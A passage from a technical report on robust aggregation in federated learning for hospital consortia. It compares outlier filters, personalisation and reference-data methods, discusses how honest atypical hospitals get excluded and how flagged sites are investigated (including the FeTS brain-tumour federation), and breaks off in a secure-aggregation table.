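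A rare disease can put a six-hospital consortium exactly at the breakdown point. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that only one honest hospital has patients with a rare marker, and that the coefficient that best fits its records is $z$. A bad hospital claims to have such patients too, with records for which the best coefficient is 0. The other four hospitals' gradients for this coefficient are always zero. Among the five honest hospitals, the variance of the gradients is then four times the square of their average, so $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 4$. The server cannot tell which of the two reports is honest, and its error can be arbitrarily large because $z$ can be any size.

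If a second honest hospital has such patients and its records agree with the first's, $B^2$ falls to 1.5, and the server has two matching reports against one. The server still needs a rule other than the coordinate-wise median, which cannot use the matching reports.

Allouah and colleagues also tested how many bad clients it takes to make these defences fail. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine bad clients that reversed the sign of their updates. They tested the trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, each after a step that averages every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were bad, although the older theory put the limit at a half. Few hospitals differ as much as clients with one digit each, so a real consortium might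 tolerate a larger fraction of bad clients.

### How the proof works

The proof extends the three-hospital example to any number of hospitals by dividing them into three groups:

- $f$ hospitals have the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}(\theta - z)^2$.
- $n - 2f$ hospitals have the loss $\frac{1}{2K}\theta^2$.
- $f$ hospitals have the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\theta^2$.

In one scenario the last group is bad, and in the other the first group is. The middle group is honest in both. When the last group is bad, the honest optimum is

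$$\theta^* = \frac{f\alpha}{(n - 2f)/K + f\alpha}\, z$$

and when the first group is bad, it is 0. The server cannot tell which scenario it is in, so its model is at least $\theta^*/2$ from one of the two optima. Setting $n = 3$ and $f = \alpha = K = 1$ gives the original example.

The rest of the proof makes $\theta^*$ as large as the dissimilarity condition allows. A larger $K$ makes the middle group's loss flatter, so those hospitals have less influence on the optimum, and $\theta^*$ moves towards $z$. But a flatter middle group also differs more in curvature from the other honest hospitals, which requires a larger $B$.

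Take six hospitals with one bad, and set $G = \mu = 1$. If $B = 0$, all the curvatures must be equal, so $\alpha = K = 1$, and the largest permitted $z$ is 2.5. The two possible optima are 0.5 and 0. The model is therefore off by at least 0.25, and the excess loss is at least 1/32. If $B^2 = 3$, the proof uses $\alpha = K = 4$ and $z = 1.25$. The losses are

$$2(\theta - 1.25)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{8}\theta^2 \ \text{(four hospitals)}, \qquad 2\theta^2$$

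The possible optima are now 1 and 0, so the model is off by at least 0.5 and the excess loss is at least 1/8. The error is larger even though $z$ is smaller, because the four middle hospitals hardly affect the answer. Once $B^2$ reaches 4, the condition no longer limits $K$. The middle group can then be arbitrarily flat, with $z^2$ increasing in proportion to $K$, so the error has no limit.

### How close a filter can come

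The minimum error would be of little interest if every known filter did far worse. Allouah and colleagues therefore prove a matching upper bound for training in which hospitals send one exact gradient per round. If the server's rule has robustness coefficient $\kappa$, as defined earlier, and $\kappa B^2 < 1$, the excess loss eventually falls to at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1 - \kappa B^2)}$$

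The best possible coefficient is $f/(n - 2f)$, or 0.25 for six hospitals with one of them bad. A rule with this coefficient would work for any $B^2$ below 4, with an error bound four times the minimum. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule with exactly this coefficient.

The proven guarantees for ordinary filters cover much less. The upper bounds on $\kappa$ that Bareilles and colleagues proved for this consortium guarantee that $\kappa B^2$ is less than 1 only if $B^2$ is below 0.14 for Krum and 0.27 for Multi-Krum. The true values of $\kappa$ may be lower, so these rules could tolerate a larger $B^2$, but the proof may not cover a consortium whose hospitals' losses differ noticeably in curvature.

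The bound on training speed also worsens by the factor $1 - \kappa B^2$. With the best coefficient and $B^2 = 3$, that factor is a quarter, so bad hospitals might make training about four times slower as well as less accurate. Allouah and colleagues saw some slowing in experiments but do not know whether it is unavoidable.

### The price of caution

A server that guards against bad hospitals can lose accuracy even when every hospital is honest. Suppose five hospitals send 0 and the sixth sends 1. If the sixth is bad, the honest hospitals' updates have zero variance. A rule with a finite robustness coefficient for $f = 1$ must then return exactly 0, because its permitted error is a multiple of that variance. If all six are honest, the server receives the same values and must still return 0, although the correct average is 1/6. Any rule with this guarantee must therefore ignore a lone honest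 hospital when the others agree, however good its records are.

Centred clipping with a fixed radius lacks this guarantee because it can give the sixth hospital some influence here. This may help explain why clipping did so little harm to honest hospitals in Malkani's audit.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that the worst-case error without attackers rises with the number of bad clients that a rule can tolerate. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend the analysis to cases where some clients are bad but the server assumes the wrong number. If the server assumes $\hat f$ bad clients and there are really $f$, with $f \le \hat f$, the robustness coefficient is at least

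$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

The table gives this minimum for six hospitals.

| Bad hospitals assumed | None bad | One bad | Two bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Some rules that assume a maximum number of attackers can fail completely when there are more. For example, if four honest hospitals send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and two attackers each send 1,000, a trimmed mean that assumes one attacker discards 0.7 and one of the 1,000s. The average of the rest is about 251. Chen and colleagues also construct a case in which assuming too few bad clients makes training diverge for any starting model and any fixed learning rate.

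The median avoids this failure, but it always guards against as many bad hospitals as possible. For six honest hospitals, its coefficient is 0.50, the same as for a trimmed mean that assumes two bad ones.

Chen and colleagues prove that guarding against malicious clients can harm training even when every client is honest. In their proof, a minority of $\hat f$ clients have one optimum and all the others have another. The rule must return the majority's update in case the minority is malicious, so the minority's data never affect the model. The resulting minimum error is proportional to $G^2$, so it is larger when hospitals differ more. For the best rule they analyse, the upper bound on the error is 84 times the lower bound, so the theory shows how the error grows but leaves its actual size very uncertain.

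They measured the loss of accuracy on small photographs in ten classes, using 16 clients and a trimmed mean. In some runs, four clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy for a very uneven Dirichlet split ($\alpha = 0.1$) and a fairly even one ($\alpha = 10$).

| Bad clients assumed | None bad, uneven data | None bad, even data | Four bad, uneven data | Four bad, even data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
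| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 62.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Assuming three bad clients when there were four was disastrous. With even data, assuming too many caused a loss of at most about two and a half points. With uneven data and no bad clients, assuming four caused a loss of 17 points and assuming seven a loss of 22. A consortium whose hospitals have similar data can therefore overestimate the number of bad clients with little harm, while one whose hospitals differ has to weigh the certain loss from overestimating against the risk of disaster from underestimating.

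On the uneven split, a server that assumed four bad clients did better when four were bad than when none were, probably because many of the extreme values it discarded were noise, so it discarded fewer honest ones. A subtler attack than random noise would probably have lowered the scores in the last two columns.

Karimireddy and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in their bucketing paper when they trained a model on handwritten digits from 20 honest clients. They made each digit rarer than the one before, so some clients held most of the information about the rare digits. Plain averaging and centred clipping both reached 98.8% accuracy, while Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. They say that the models trained with the three weaker rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. When every client had similar data, all five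 rules reached between 97.7% and 98.8%.

On real medical data, outlier removal lowered scores by less, but the pattern was the same in both six-client consortia. In Malkani's runs without attackers, the trimmed mean, set to allow for one bad client, scored lower than the plain mean, and the median, which in effect allows for two, scored lower still. The heart data were an exception.

### What the theorems do not show

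These worst-case results show that, for any rule, some combination of hospitals and attacker will defeat it, but a particular consortium may be in an easier position. An attacker might have to guess what a plausible hospital would send. Or the attacker might be able to alter only the labels, and Peng and colleagues showed that the plain mean can then have a better guarantee than the filters.

The theorems also do not give values of $G$ and $B$ for real hospitals. Allouah and colleagues found tight values hard to determine even for handwritten digits and used approximations. A server would also not know which hospitals to include in the calculation. If it excludes an honest specialist hospital for looking suspicious, it will underestimate how much honest hospitals differ.

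If one model can fit every honest hospital's records perfectly, all their gradients are zero at that model and $G = 0$, so the lower bound on the error falls to zero. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum, provided the fraction of bad clients is small enough for the value of $B$. Large neural networks can often fit their training records very closely, so this result may apply to some imaging models. But contradictory labels would rule out a perfect fit, and a close fit to past records does not guarantee good predictions for new patients.

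The theorems measure only the average loss over honest hospitals, so an algorithm with the lowest possible error could still be unfair to an atypical hospital.

Most importantly, the proofs assume that the server treats both scenarios as possible and has no other information. In practice, a consortium may know that the first hospital specialises in heart disease, or that the third recently had a security breach. Suppose this makes the third hospital nine times as likely as the first to be the bad one. In the three-hospital example, the model with the lowest expected loss is then $0.45z$ instead of $z/4$, and the expected excess loss falls from $0.031z^2$ to $0.011z^2$. A trusted set of patient records could also help, by giving the server evidence about the patients from a source other than the suspected hospitals.

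## Which changes to training keep unusual hospitals in?

An atypical hospital is easier to keep in training when at least one other hospital resembles it. In a consortium of six, several repairs to outlier filters that use only the hospitals' updates can restore some influence to two similar hospitals, but not to one that resembles no other. Keeping that hospital in requires either outside information about its patients or a partly separate model.

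Two earlier examples show the difference. In one, six hospitals send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 and 4.0. The hospital that sends 4.0 is an honest specialist, so the right average includes it and is 1.52. In the other, only one or two of the six hospitals have patients with a rare marker. Those hospitals send 1 for the marker's coefficient and the others send 0.

### Mixing updates before filtering

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing after finding that median-like rules could fail even with no attacker present. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group and applies an ordinary filter to the averages. Averaging divides the variance among honest inputs by $s$, so an unusual hospital stands out less.

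*Fixing by Mixing* proposes nearest-neighbour mixing instead, because random groups can turn out badly. The server replaces each update with

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{j \in M_i} \Delta_j$$

where $M_i$ contains the $n - f$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$, including $\Delta_i$ itself. It then applies a filter to the mixed updates. With $n = 6$ and $f = 1$, each hospital's update becomes the average of all the updates except the one farthest from it.

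The table gives the combined value for the rare marker's coefficient, treating it as the only parameter.

| Method | One hospital has such patients | Two hospitals have such patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Bucketing in pairs, then median | 0 | 0.40 on average |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then median | 0 | 0.20 |

Bucketing works for two unusual hospitals because they usually fall into different pairs. Two of the three pairs then average 0.5, so the median is 0.5. With only one unusual hospital, two pairs always average 0, so the median is 0.

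Neither method keeps in the specialist that sends 4.0. Under bucketing, its pair always has the highest average, so the median never uses that pair, and the specialist's partner also loses its influence for the round. Over all 15 ways of pairing the hospitals, the result averages 1.13, compared with 1.05 for the median alone. Nearest-neighbour mixing turns each of the other five updates into 1.02 and the specialist's into 1.68, so the median is 1.02. This is ideal if the specialist is an attacker, but it is slightly further from 1.52 than the median without mixing, 1.05.

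Bucketing also leaves a small consortium with very few groups. One bad hospital can spoil a whole group, and in the worst case every bad hospital is in a different group. The table shows how many bad hospitals the median can tolerate in that worst case.

| Hospitals | Group size | Groups | Tolerated without bucketing | Tolerated with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
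| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 16 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 |

Four hospitals therefore cannot use bucketing if one might be bad. Six can use pairs, but only if at most one is bad. The original Krum needs at least five inputs, so with pairs it needs nine hospitals. Karimireddy and colleagues' formula for the group size gives $s = 1$ for Krum with one bad hospital in six, which only shuffles the updates.

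*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing on handwritten digits. The experiment had 20 clients, with half of the data sorted by label and the other half dealt out at random. With bucketing, the filters failed once more than four clients were bad, although they could tolerate at least six without it. With nearest-neighbour mixing, they remained accurate with nine bad clients. But when six clients were bad and more than 80% of the data was sorted, the filters failed even with mixing. Wang and colleagues explain that an honest client's nearest neighbours then tend to include attackers.

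Nearest-neighbour mixing does not leave too few groups, so four hospitals can use it, but its proven benefit is for larger consortia. Wang and colleagues cite a result that mixing improves a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ when the fraction of bad clients is below $\kappa/(8 + 9\kappa)$. That limit is below one ninth for any $\kappa$, so a consortium with one bad hospital needs at least ten members to meet it. The result does not guarantee a benefit for smaller consortia, but mixing may still help them, as it did in the tests with nine bad clients out of 20, a fraction well above the limit.

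### A rule that ignores distant updates completely

Wang and colleagues' own proposal is a new filter, the truncated-quadratic rule. It resembles centred clipping, but where clipping shortens a distant update, the new rule gives it no weight at all. Starting from a reference point $v$, the server repeats the step

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, \lVert \Delta_i - v \rVert \le \tau} (\Delta_i - v)$$

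With a threshold of $\tau = 0.5$, the six updates in the example give 1.02, while repeated clipping with the same radius gives 1.12. If the update of 4.0 is malicious, clipping leaves an error of 0.10. Wang and colleagues call this error a bias and prove that it grows with the fraction of bad clients and the differences between honest ones.

But if the 4.0 comes from an honest specialist, the new rule removes that 0.10, which is all the influence the specialist has left. The property that Wang and colleagues criticise let Barcelona keep 83% of its equal share in Malkani's audit. So the truncated-quadratic rule defends better against conspicuous attackers but is more likely to exclude honest hospitals.

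The rule also needs a threshold. Wang and colleagues derive

$$\tau^2 = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\left(D^2 + V\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the assumed fraction of bad clients, $D$ is the distance from $v$ to the honest mean, and $V$ is the variance of the honest updates. The server knows neither the honest mean nor the variance. It substitutes the median of each parameter for the mean. For the variance, it takes each parameter's median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), squares it and adds up the results.

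These estimates allow for little of the variation that a rare disease causes between hospitals. If at least four of the six hospitals send 0 for the marker's coefficient, the median absolute deviation is 0. Hospitals that have patients with the disease then lie farther from the others, but the threshold does not increase to account for the difference.

The assumed number of attackers also affects which hospitals are dropped. In the example, a server that starts from the median and assumes one bad hospital gets a threshold of 0.56 and drops only the hospital that sent 4.0. When the number is unknown, Wang and colleagues suggest assuming the largest possible minority, which is two of the six hospitals here. The threshold then starts at 0.35, and within two steps the server also drops the hospital that sent 1.4. The result settles at 0.93.

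The table gives some of their results on digits, with six bad clients out of 20 and half of the data sorted by label. They tested clipping using an equivalent rule based on the Huber loss. Bit flipping corrupts the values in an update. The last column covers an enlarged version of the inner-product attack that Xie and colleagues designed.

| Rule | "A Little Is Enough" | Mimic | Bit flipping | Enlarged inner-product attack |
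|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated-quadratic | 93.4% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.4% |
| Huber (clipping) | 95.1% | 96.3% | 9.8% | 80.2% |
| Median | 92.7% | 92.4% | 91.1% | 86.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 92.8% | 94.0% | 82.7% | 75.4% |

The new rule had the best worst case by a clear margin, but the Huber rule did better against the two subtle attacks. The last column is hard to interpret because the printed formula multiplies the honest average by a positive number. Unless the sign is a misprint, this attack makes training overshoot in the right direction rather than reversing it.

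A group of four to six hospitals could use the rule, since it requires only an honest majority. Wang and colleagues prove the same robustness coefficient for the rule and for clipping, so its guarantee is no reason to prefer it. For six hospitals with one bad, that coefficient is about 2.6, while the best possible is 0.25. They do not report how often the rule excluded honest clients.

### Masking parameters instead of removing hospitals

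Another approach keeps every hospital but reduces the parts of its model that seem least relevant to what it knows. Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and Nocera (2025), in *Privacy Preserving and Robust Aggregation for Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Non-IID Settings*, designed such a method, class-aware gradient masking, for federations of institutions. It has four steps:

1. The server tests each client's model on its own labelled images and finds the class that the model recognises best.
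2. It computes the gradient of the model's loss on images of that class. The half of the parameters with the largest gradients get a mask value of 1, and the others get 0.5.
3. It averages the new mask with the client's mask from the previous round, so that masks change gradually.
4. It multiplies each client's parameters by their mask values and averages the results, giving more weight to clients whose masks have a larger total.

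A hospital whose model recognises a rare lesion well would therefore keep its full influence over the parameters that matter most for that lesion. The method can run with any number of hospitals and does not use reported sample sizes, so no hospital can gain influence by exaggerating them.

The formulas raise two doubts. Every mask has the same proportion of ones, so all the totals are equal and the weights in the fourth step have no effect. The averaging also doesn't correct for the masks, so if every client has the value 1 for some parameter, the shared model gets a value between 0.5 and 1. A consortium should check whether the software behaves the same way.

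In tests with ten clients, no attackers and very unevenly split data, masking raised accuracy on small photographs from 52.4% with FedAvg to 60.2%. On images of clothing, it lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 78.2%.

Arazzi and colleagues say that they did not design masking specifically as a defence, and their backdoor tests show that it is a weak one. With one malicious client out of ten and photographs distributed very unevenly, masking reduced the backdoor's success rate on marked images from 36.7% under FedAvg to 12.6%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal images from 47.6% to 35.2%. With three malicious clients, accuracy on normal images fell to 11.7%, close to guessing, while FedAvg kept 49.3%. They argue that such a large drop makes the attack easy to detect, but the consortium would still have lost its model. They did not compare masking with the median or any other robust rule.

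The main added assumption is that the server has labelled images of every class. If the server has no images of a rare lesion, the method cannot detect a hospital's expertise in it. If the server's images come from a different scanner than the hospital's, the method may wrongly estimate what the hospital's model does well.

### Trusted reference data

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2020, relies on clean data held by the server, as OptiGradTrust does. As Ding and colleagues describe it, the server trains on a small reference dataset and gives each client a trust score based on the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's own update. The method doesn't need an honest majority, so in principle it can work with four hospitals even if most are bad.

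The result depends on whose patients are in the reference data. Suppose each update has two parameters, one for a common condition and one for the rare marker. Five ordinary hospitals send (1, 0) and the specialist sends (1, 2). If the server's patients all have the common condition, its own update is (1, 0). The ordinary hospitals then score 1 and the specialist scores 0.45, so the specialist gets 8% of the total weight instead of an equal share of 17%. If the reference data include enough patients with the rare marker to make the server's update (1, 1), the specialist gets 21%.

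A reference set can therefore exclude the same unusual hospitals it is meant to keep in. If one large hospital supplies the records, the server will favour updates from hospitals that resemble it. A random sample from the whole consortium is not much better. If the server drew 250 images at random from the skin-lesion training data, about 134 would come from Barcelona and five from Vienna's Heine camera. Taking equal numbers from each hospital would represent unusual patients better, but an unreliable or malicious hospital could then corrupt part of the reference set, so somebody independent would have to check the records. Hospitals would also have to share some patient data, which federated learning is supposed to avoid.

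Ding and colleagues included FLTrust in their backdoor tests of FedDLAD. With FLTrust, the backdoor worked on 2% of marked photographs under a moderately uneven split ($\alpha = 1$) and on 51% under a more uneven one ($\alpha = 0.5$). With FedAvg, it worked on about 85% in both cases. Under the more uneven split, accuracy on normal clothing images was 80% with FLTrust and 91% with FedAvg. Ding and colleagues say FLTrust becomes ineffective when the clients' data differ substantially from the server's. FLTrust competes with their own method, but the cosine example shows why such a weakness is likely.

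### Correcting false exclusions

FedDLAD, Ding and colleagues' own method, readmits the untrusted clients whose updates are closest in direction to the trusted group's average. It readmits up to a set number, and only those with a positive cosine similarity to that average.

In Ding and colleagues' tests on three image collections with uneven data, readmission raised accuracy modestly, by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. It also made the backdoor succeed slightly more often on clothing images (3.5% of marked images instead of 1.8%) and less often on the other two collections. The researchers do not report how many of the readmitted clients were honest.

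With six hospitals, readmitting a specialist hospital could be worse than excluding it. In the two-parameter example, five hospitals send 0 for the rare marker, so both quartiles are 0 and any other value counts as an outlier. FedDLAD reverses the sign of outlying values before it readmits anyone, so the specialist's update changes from (1, 2) to (1, −2). Its similarity to the trusted average is still 0.45, so the server readmits it with a sixth of the total weight. The marker's coefficient then moves by −0.33, whereas the honest average would move it by +0.33 and excluding the specialist would not move it at all. With two such hospitals and the usual multiplier of 1.5, the server would leave their values unchanged.

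In *FedCLEAN*, Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2025) try to prevent false exclusions. Before federated training starts, their server trains a copy of the model on 250 labelled images and records its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each image. The server then trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, on these activations as examples of honest training. In each round, the server runs the same images through every client's model and measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activations.

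The server sorts the clients by this error and accepts the one with the lowest. It goes on accepting the next client until it reaches a gap in the errors of at least

$$0.3 \times (\text{highest error} - \text{lowest error})$$

and then blocks everyone beyond the gap. Unlike a filter that always drops $f$ clients, this method can accept everybody.

Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FedCLEAN on images of digits and clothing, with 100 clients, half of which took part in each round. When nobody attacked, it blocked less than 1% of honest clients, whereas an earlier version had blocked nearly half. During the attacks, it blocked no honest clients and caught every attacker. The attacks were sign reversal, added noise, constant values and updates multiplied by ten, all of which are easier to detect than an attack designed to stay close to honest updates. The researchers did not test backdoors.

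The low rate of false exclusions depends on having many clients. Four hospitals have only three gaps between their errors, so the largest gap is at least a third of the full range. That always exceeds the limit of 0.3, so the server must block at least one hospital in every round, even if all four are honest. If the errors of six honest hospitals were distributed uniformly at random, the server would block at least one of them in about 95% of rounds. With 50 clients, the chance would be almost zero. A higher limit would reduce false exclusions in a small consortium but would also let more attackers through.

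The honest clients in these tests also shared their classes with other clients. In one set-up, each client had only two of the ten classes, but there were 100 clients, so about 20 on average would have had each class. FedCLEAN's results therefore do not show how it would treat the only hospital with a particular disease.

### Letting hospitals have separate models

Filters harm an atypical hospital mainly because all the hospitals must use the same model. Personalised methods relax this requirement. FedBN, for example, keeps only the normalisation layers local. Arazzi and colleagues describe others that balance a local objective against the shared one. A simple version has hospital $i$ choose its own parameters $v_i$ by minimising

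$$F_i(v_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert v_i - w \rVert^2$$

where $w$ is the shared model and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v_i$ stays close to it. The penalty is the same as FedProx's, but the hospital uses the resulting model for its own patients.

Suppose the six numbers are again each hospital's best parameter value and all the losses have a curvature of 1. Then

$$v_i = \frac{\theta_i^* + \lambda w}{1 + \lambda}$$

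If the server uses the median, the shared value is 1.05. With $\lambda = 1$, the specialist's own model has a value of 2.53, much closer to its patients' 4.0, even though the filter gave it hardly any influence. Personal models also partly protect the other hospitals, because an attack that shifts the shared value by 0.5 shifts each personal model by only 0.25. The consortium can therefore use a stricter filter with less harm to unusual patients, or a more lenient one with less risk to everyone.

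Personalisation works with four hospitals, but each needs enough data of its own. Switzerland has less than a sixth as many heart records as Cleveland. If patients vary equally at both, Switzerland's estimate of its own best value will be about 2.6 times as uncertain. A larger $\lambda$ reduces this noise but makes the hospital depend more on the shared model. A hospital's personal model also doesn't help patients elsewhere. If the shared model has never learned about the rare marker, a general hospital will be unprepared for a patient who has it.

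Clustering may solve that problem for groups of similar hospitals. The server groups clients with similar data or updates and trains one model per cluster, so a filter compares a cardiac hospital with other cardiac hospitals. Because updates vary less within a cluster, malicious ones are harder to disguise, but each attacker also makes up a larger share of the cluster than of the full set of hospitals.

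The lower bound on the error shows when the trade is worthwhile. If the hospitals' losses have equal curvature, the bound is proportional to $\frac{f}{n - 2f}G^2$. Clustering lowers the bound in the attacker's own cluster only if $G$ there falls below the fraction of its original value shown in the last column.

| Hospitals in the attacker's cluster | Attacker's share of a plain mean | $f/(n-2f)$ | $G$ must fall below |
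|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 | 17% | 0.25 | – |
| 5 | 20% | 0.33 | 87% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | No guarantee | – |

Splitting six hospitals into two clusters of three therefore helps an affected cluster only if its honest members differ less than half as much as those in the whole consortium. A cluster of two cannot tolerate any bad hospital. Unusual hospitals are the most likely to end up in such small clusters, or in a cluster of one, which means training alone.

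If the server forms clusters from the updates, an attacker can target the specialist by imitating its updates, and in a cluster of two it would have half of the influence over the specialist's model. Arazzi and colleagues also warn that the similarity scores and summaries these methods exchange can reveal sensitive information about clients. A consortium could instead form clusters from documented facts, such as scanner type and medical specialty, which are harder to fake. It should still check who controls each cluster. In the skin-image data, Vienna's three cameras, which might seem a natural cluster, all belong to one university, so an intruder there could control every member.

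## What should a consortium do when a hospital is flagged?

A consortium should treat a flag as a reason to investigate, because an outlier filter can detect an unusual update but not its cause. A consortium has few members and a contract with each, so the server's operator can call the hospital and ask what has changed. The cause may be a new scanner, a software upgrade or a new clinic.

Meanwhile, the server should leave out the hospital's updates at once if they are grossly corrupted. Otherwise it can save a copy of the model and pause training. The saved copy matters because a faulty hospital's past contributions stay in the model even after the hospital leaves.

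### The checks, from cheapest to most expensive

The consortium first checks the hospital's data formats and label codes. The hospital runs a script on its own records and reports only summaries, such as units, image sizes, missing values and the number of records with each label. If it records blood glucose in millimoles per litre while the others use milligrams per decilitre, its values will be 18 times too small.

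This check may not catch every label-mapping error. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a federation that trained a model to outline brain tumours, using the codes 1 for dead tissue in the tumour's core, 2 for swollen tissue around the tumour and 4 for the part that absorbs contrast dye. A simple check of permitted values would catch a site that used 1, 2 and 3, but not a site that swapped 1 and 2.

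The consortium should therefore also have a random sample of records inspected, ideally by a specialist from another hospital who does not see the original labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one error. The chance falls to 26% if 1% are wrong.

Next, every hospital tests the shared model on its own patients and returns the scores. A low score at the flagged hospital may mean that the model performs badly on its patients or that the test labels are wrong. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 and half of the test patients are sick. If a random fifth of the test labels are wrong, the measured AUC falls to 0.74 even though the model has not changed.

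Comparing several scores can narrow down the cause. The brain-tumour project separately scored the dye-absorbing part of the tumour, the core (codes 1 and 4) and the whole tumour (all three codes). A site that swapped codes 1 and 2 would have a low score for the core but normal scores for the other two regions.

The flagged hospital then trains a model on its own records, and the other hospitals test that model on their patients. The table gives the likely explanations for each result.

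| At the flagged hospital | At other hospitals | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Useful data with an unusual mix of patients, or a backdoor that ordinary tests miss |
| Works | Fails | Different patients or equipment, or a consistent labelling error |
| Fails | Fails | Random label errors, corrupted inputs or too few records |
| Fails | Works | Errors mainly in the test records, or too few test patients |

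If the hospital has reversed the codes for sick and healthy, its model will rank patients at other hospitals backwards. An AUC of 0.85 on its own data might become 0.15 on theirs, whereas a model that simply doesn't transfer would be more likely to score near 0.5.

The model's starting point can distort the result of this test. Pati and colleagues trained a separate model at each of their four largest sites, starting from a shared model that already reflected data from 16 sites. The four models' combined predictions were not significantly worse than the federated model's, possibly because the four models had retained some benefit from the variety of data behind the shared one. A flagged hospital's model should therefore start from random values, or from a model that the consortium has already evaluated elsewhere.

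The most demanding check is to train the shared model again without the hospital, as in Malkani's leave-out controls, and compare the results at every site. An improvement elsewhere does not prove that the hospital's data are faulty, because the run measures only the hospital's effect on the others. In the earlier example with six hospitals, removing the honest specialist moves the average from 1.52 to 1.02, which fits the other five better.

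The consortium can then choose a response:

- If the fault is repairable, the hospital corrects its data, and training restarts from a copy of the model saved before the fault began.
- If the labels are noisy but still informative, the server can reduce the hospital's weight until someone relabels the records.
- If the data are correct but very different, the hospital may need a partly separate model.
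- If the hospital has tampered with its updates, refuses the checks or cannot repair its data, the consortium should remove it.

Removing a hospital can make the model much less accurate for its patients, so the contract should name who decides on removal and allow the hospital to return. If the checks find nothing wrong, the hospital should stay, and the operator should loosen the filter so that it does not flag the same harmless difference in every round. The operator should still repeat the checks periodically, because an attacker could exploit the looser filter.

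### How a real federation found faulty data

The brain-tumour federation, Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS), had data on 6,314 patients from 71 sites. Of these sites, 49 took part in training directly, 16 were represented by a public dataset, and six supplied only test data.

Much of its quality control happened before training. The organisers gave every site an annotation protocol with examples of common errors, held interactive sessions, and supplied software that aligned the scans and drafted outlines for specialists to correct. They also ran a smaller federation beforehand to find technical problems. In a survey afterwards, 96% of the sites that took part in training called the documentation on preparing data essential.

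Faulty annotations still got through. Staff checked the model's scores by hand and corrected errors that clearly lowered the overall score. They found subtler errors only after training, when they looked for sites with low local scores. One such site was Site 48, which had 46 patients. A small sample of data shared by the site confirmed that its outlines were wrong.

Site 48's scores differed from the federation's average for all three tumour regions. Mixing up the three codes would not change the whole-tumour score, so it cannot fully explain these differences. Pati and colleagues show an example of the faulty outlines but do not explain how the errors arose.

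Pati and colleagues report p-values below 3 × 10⁻¹² for the difference, but these overstate the statistical evidence because they treat each training round as a separate comparison. If Site 48 set aside a fifth of its cases for testing, as the protocol required, every round tested the model on the same nine or so patients. The shared sample is better evidence of a fault than these p-values.

A low score can also mean that the model is right and the annotations are wrong. Pati and colleagues cite work by Mitchell and colleagues in which 20 neuroradiologists compared a model's outlines with specialists' reference outlines for 100 patients, without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the model's outlines higher.

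Pati and colleagues conclude that federated learning is robust to faulty data, because the overall score kept rising despite Site 48. But Site 48 had only about 0.8% of the weight in FedAvg, whereas one of six equally weighted hospitals would have 17%, so the result is weak evidence about small consortia. The researchers did not train a model without Site 48 and acknowledge that they do not know how much better it would have been.

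The published account also leaves out details useful to other consortia, such as how many sites corrected their data during training and how long the corrections took. Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts that run at each hospital and report unusually low scores.

The FeTS challenge, a competition that drew on the same network, first ran in 2021. It compared methods for training a shared model and for testing models across institutions, according to *OpenFL*, a paper on the software behind the federation. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) discuss the challenge in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. Testing at each institution helps investigate flags because, unlike a pooled score, it can show where a model fails.

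ur Rehman and colleagues describe one method linked to the challenge, FedCostWAvg, which gives more weight to hospitals with more data and larger gains during local training. An unusual hospital could gain influence this way, because the shared model has more to learn from its patients. But so could a hospital with consistently wrong labels, since its model would also improve on its own records.

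### What secure aggregation hides

Hospitals have good reason to hide their updates, because an update can reveal information about the patients in the training data. *Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection* (Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of secure aggregation in which each hospital splits its update into random pieces and distributes them.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 1, 2 and 6 for one parameter. They do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Real systems use a much larger number.

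| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A (update 1) | 40 | 70 | 93 |
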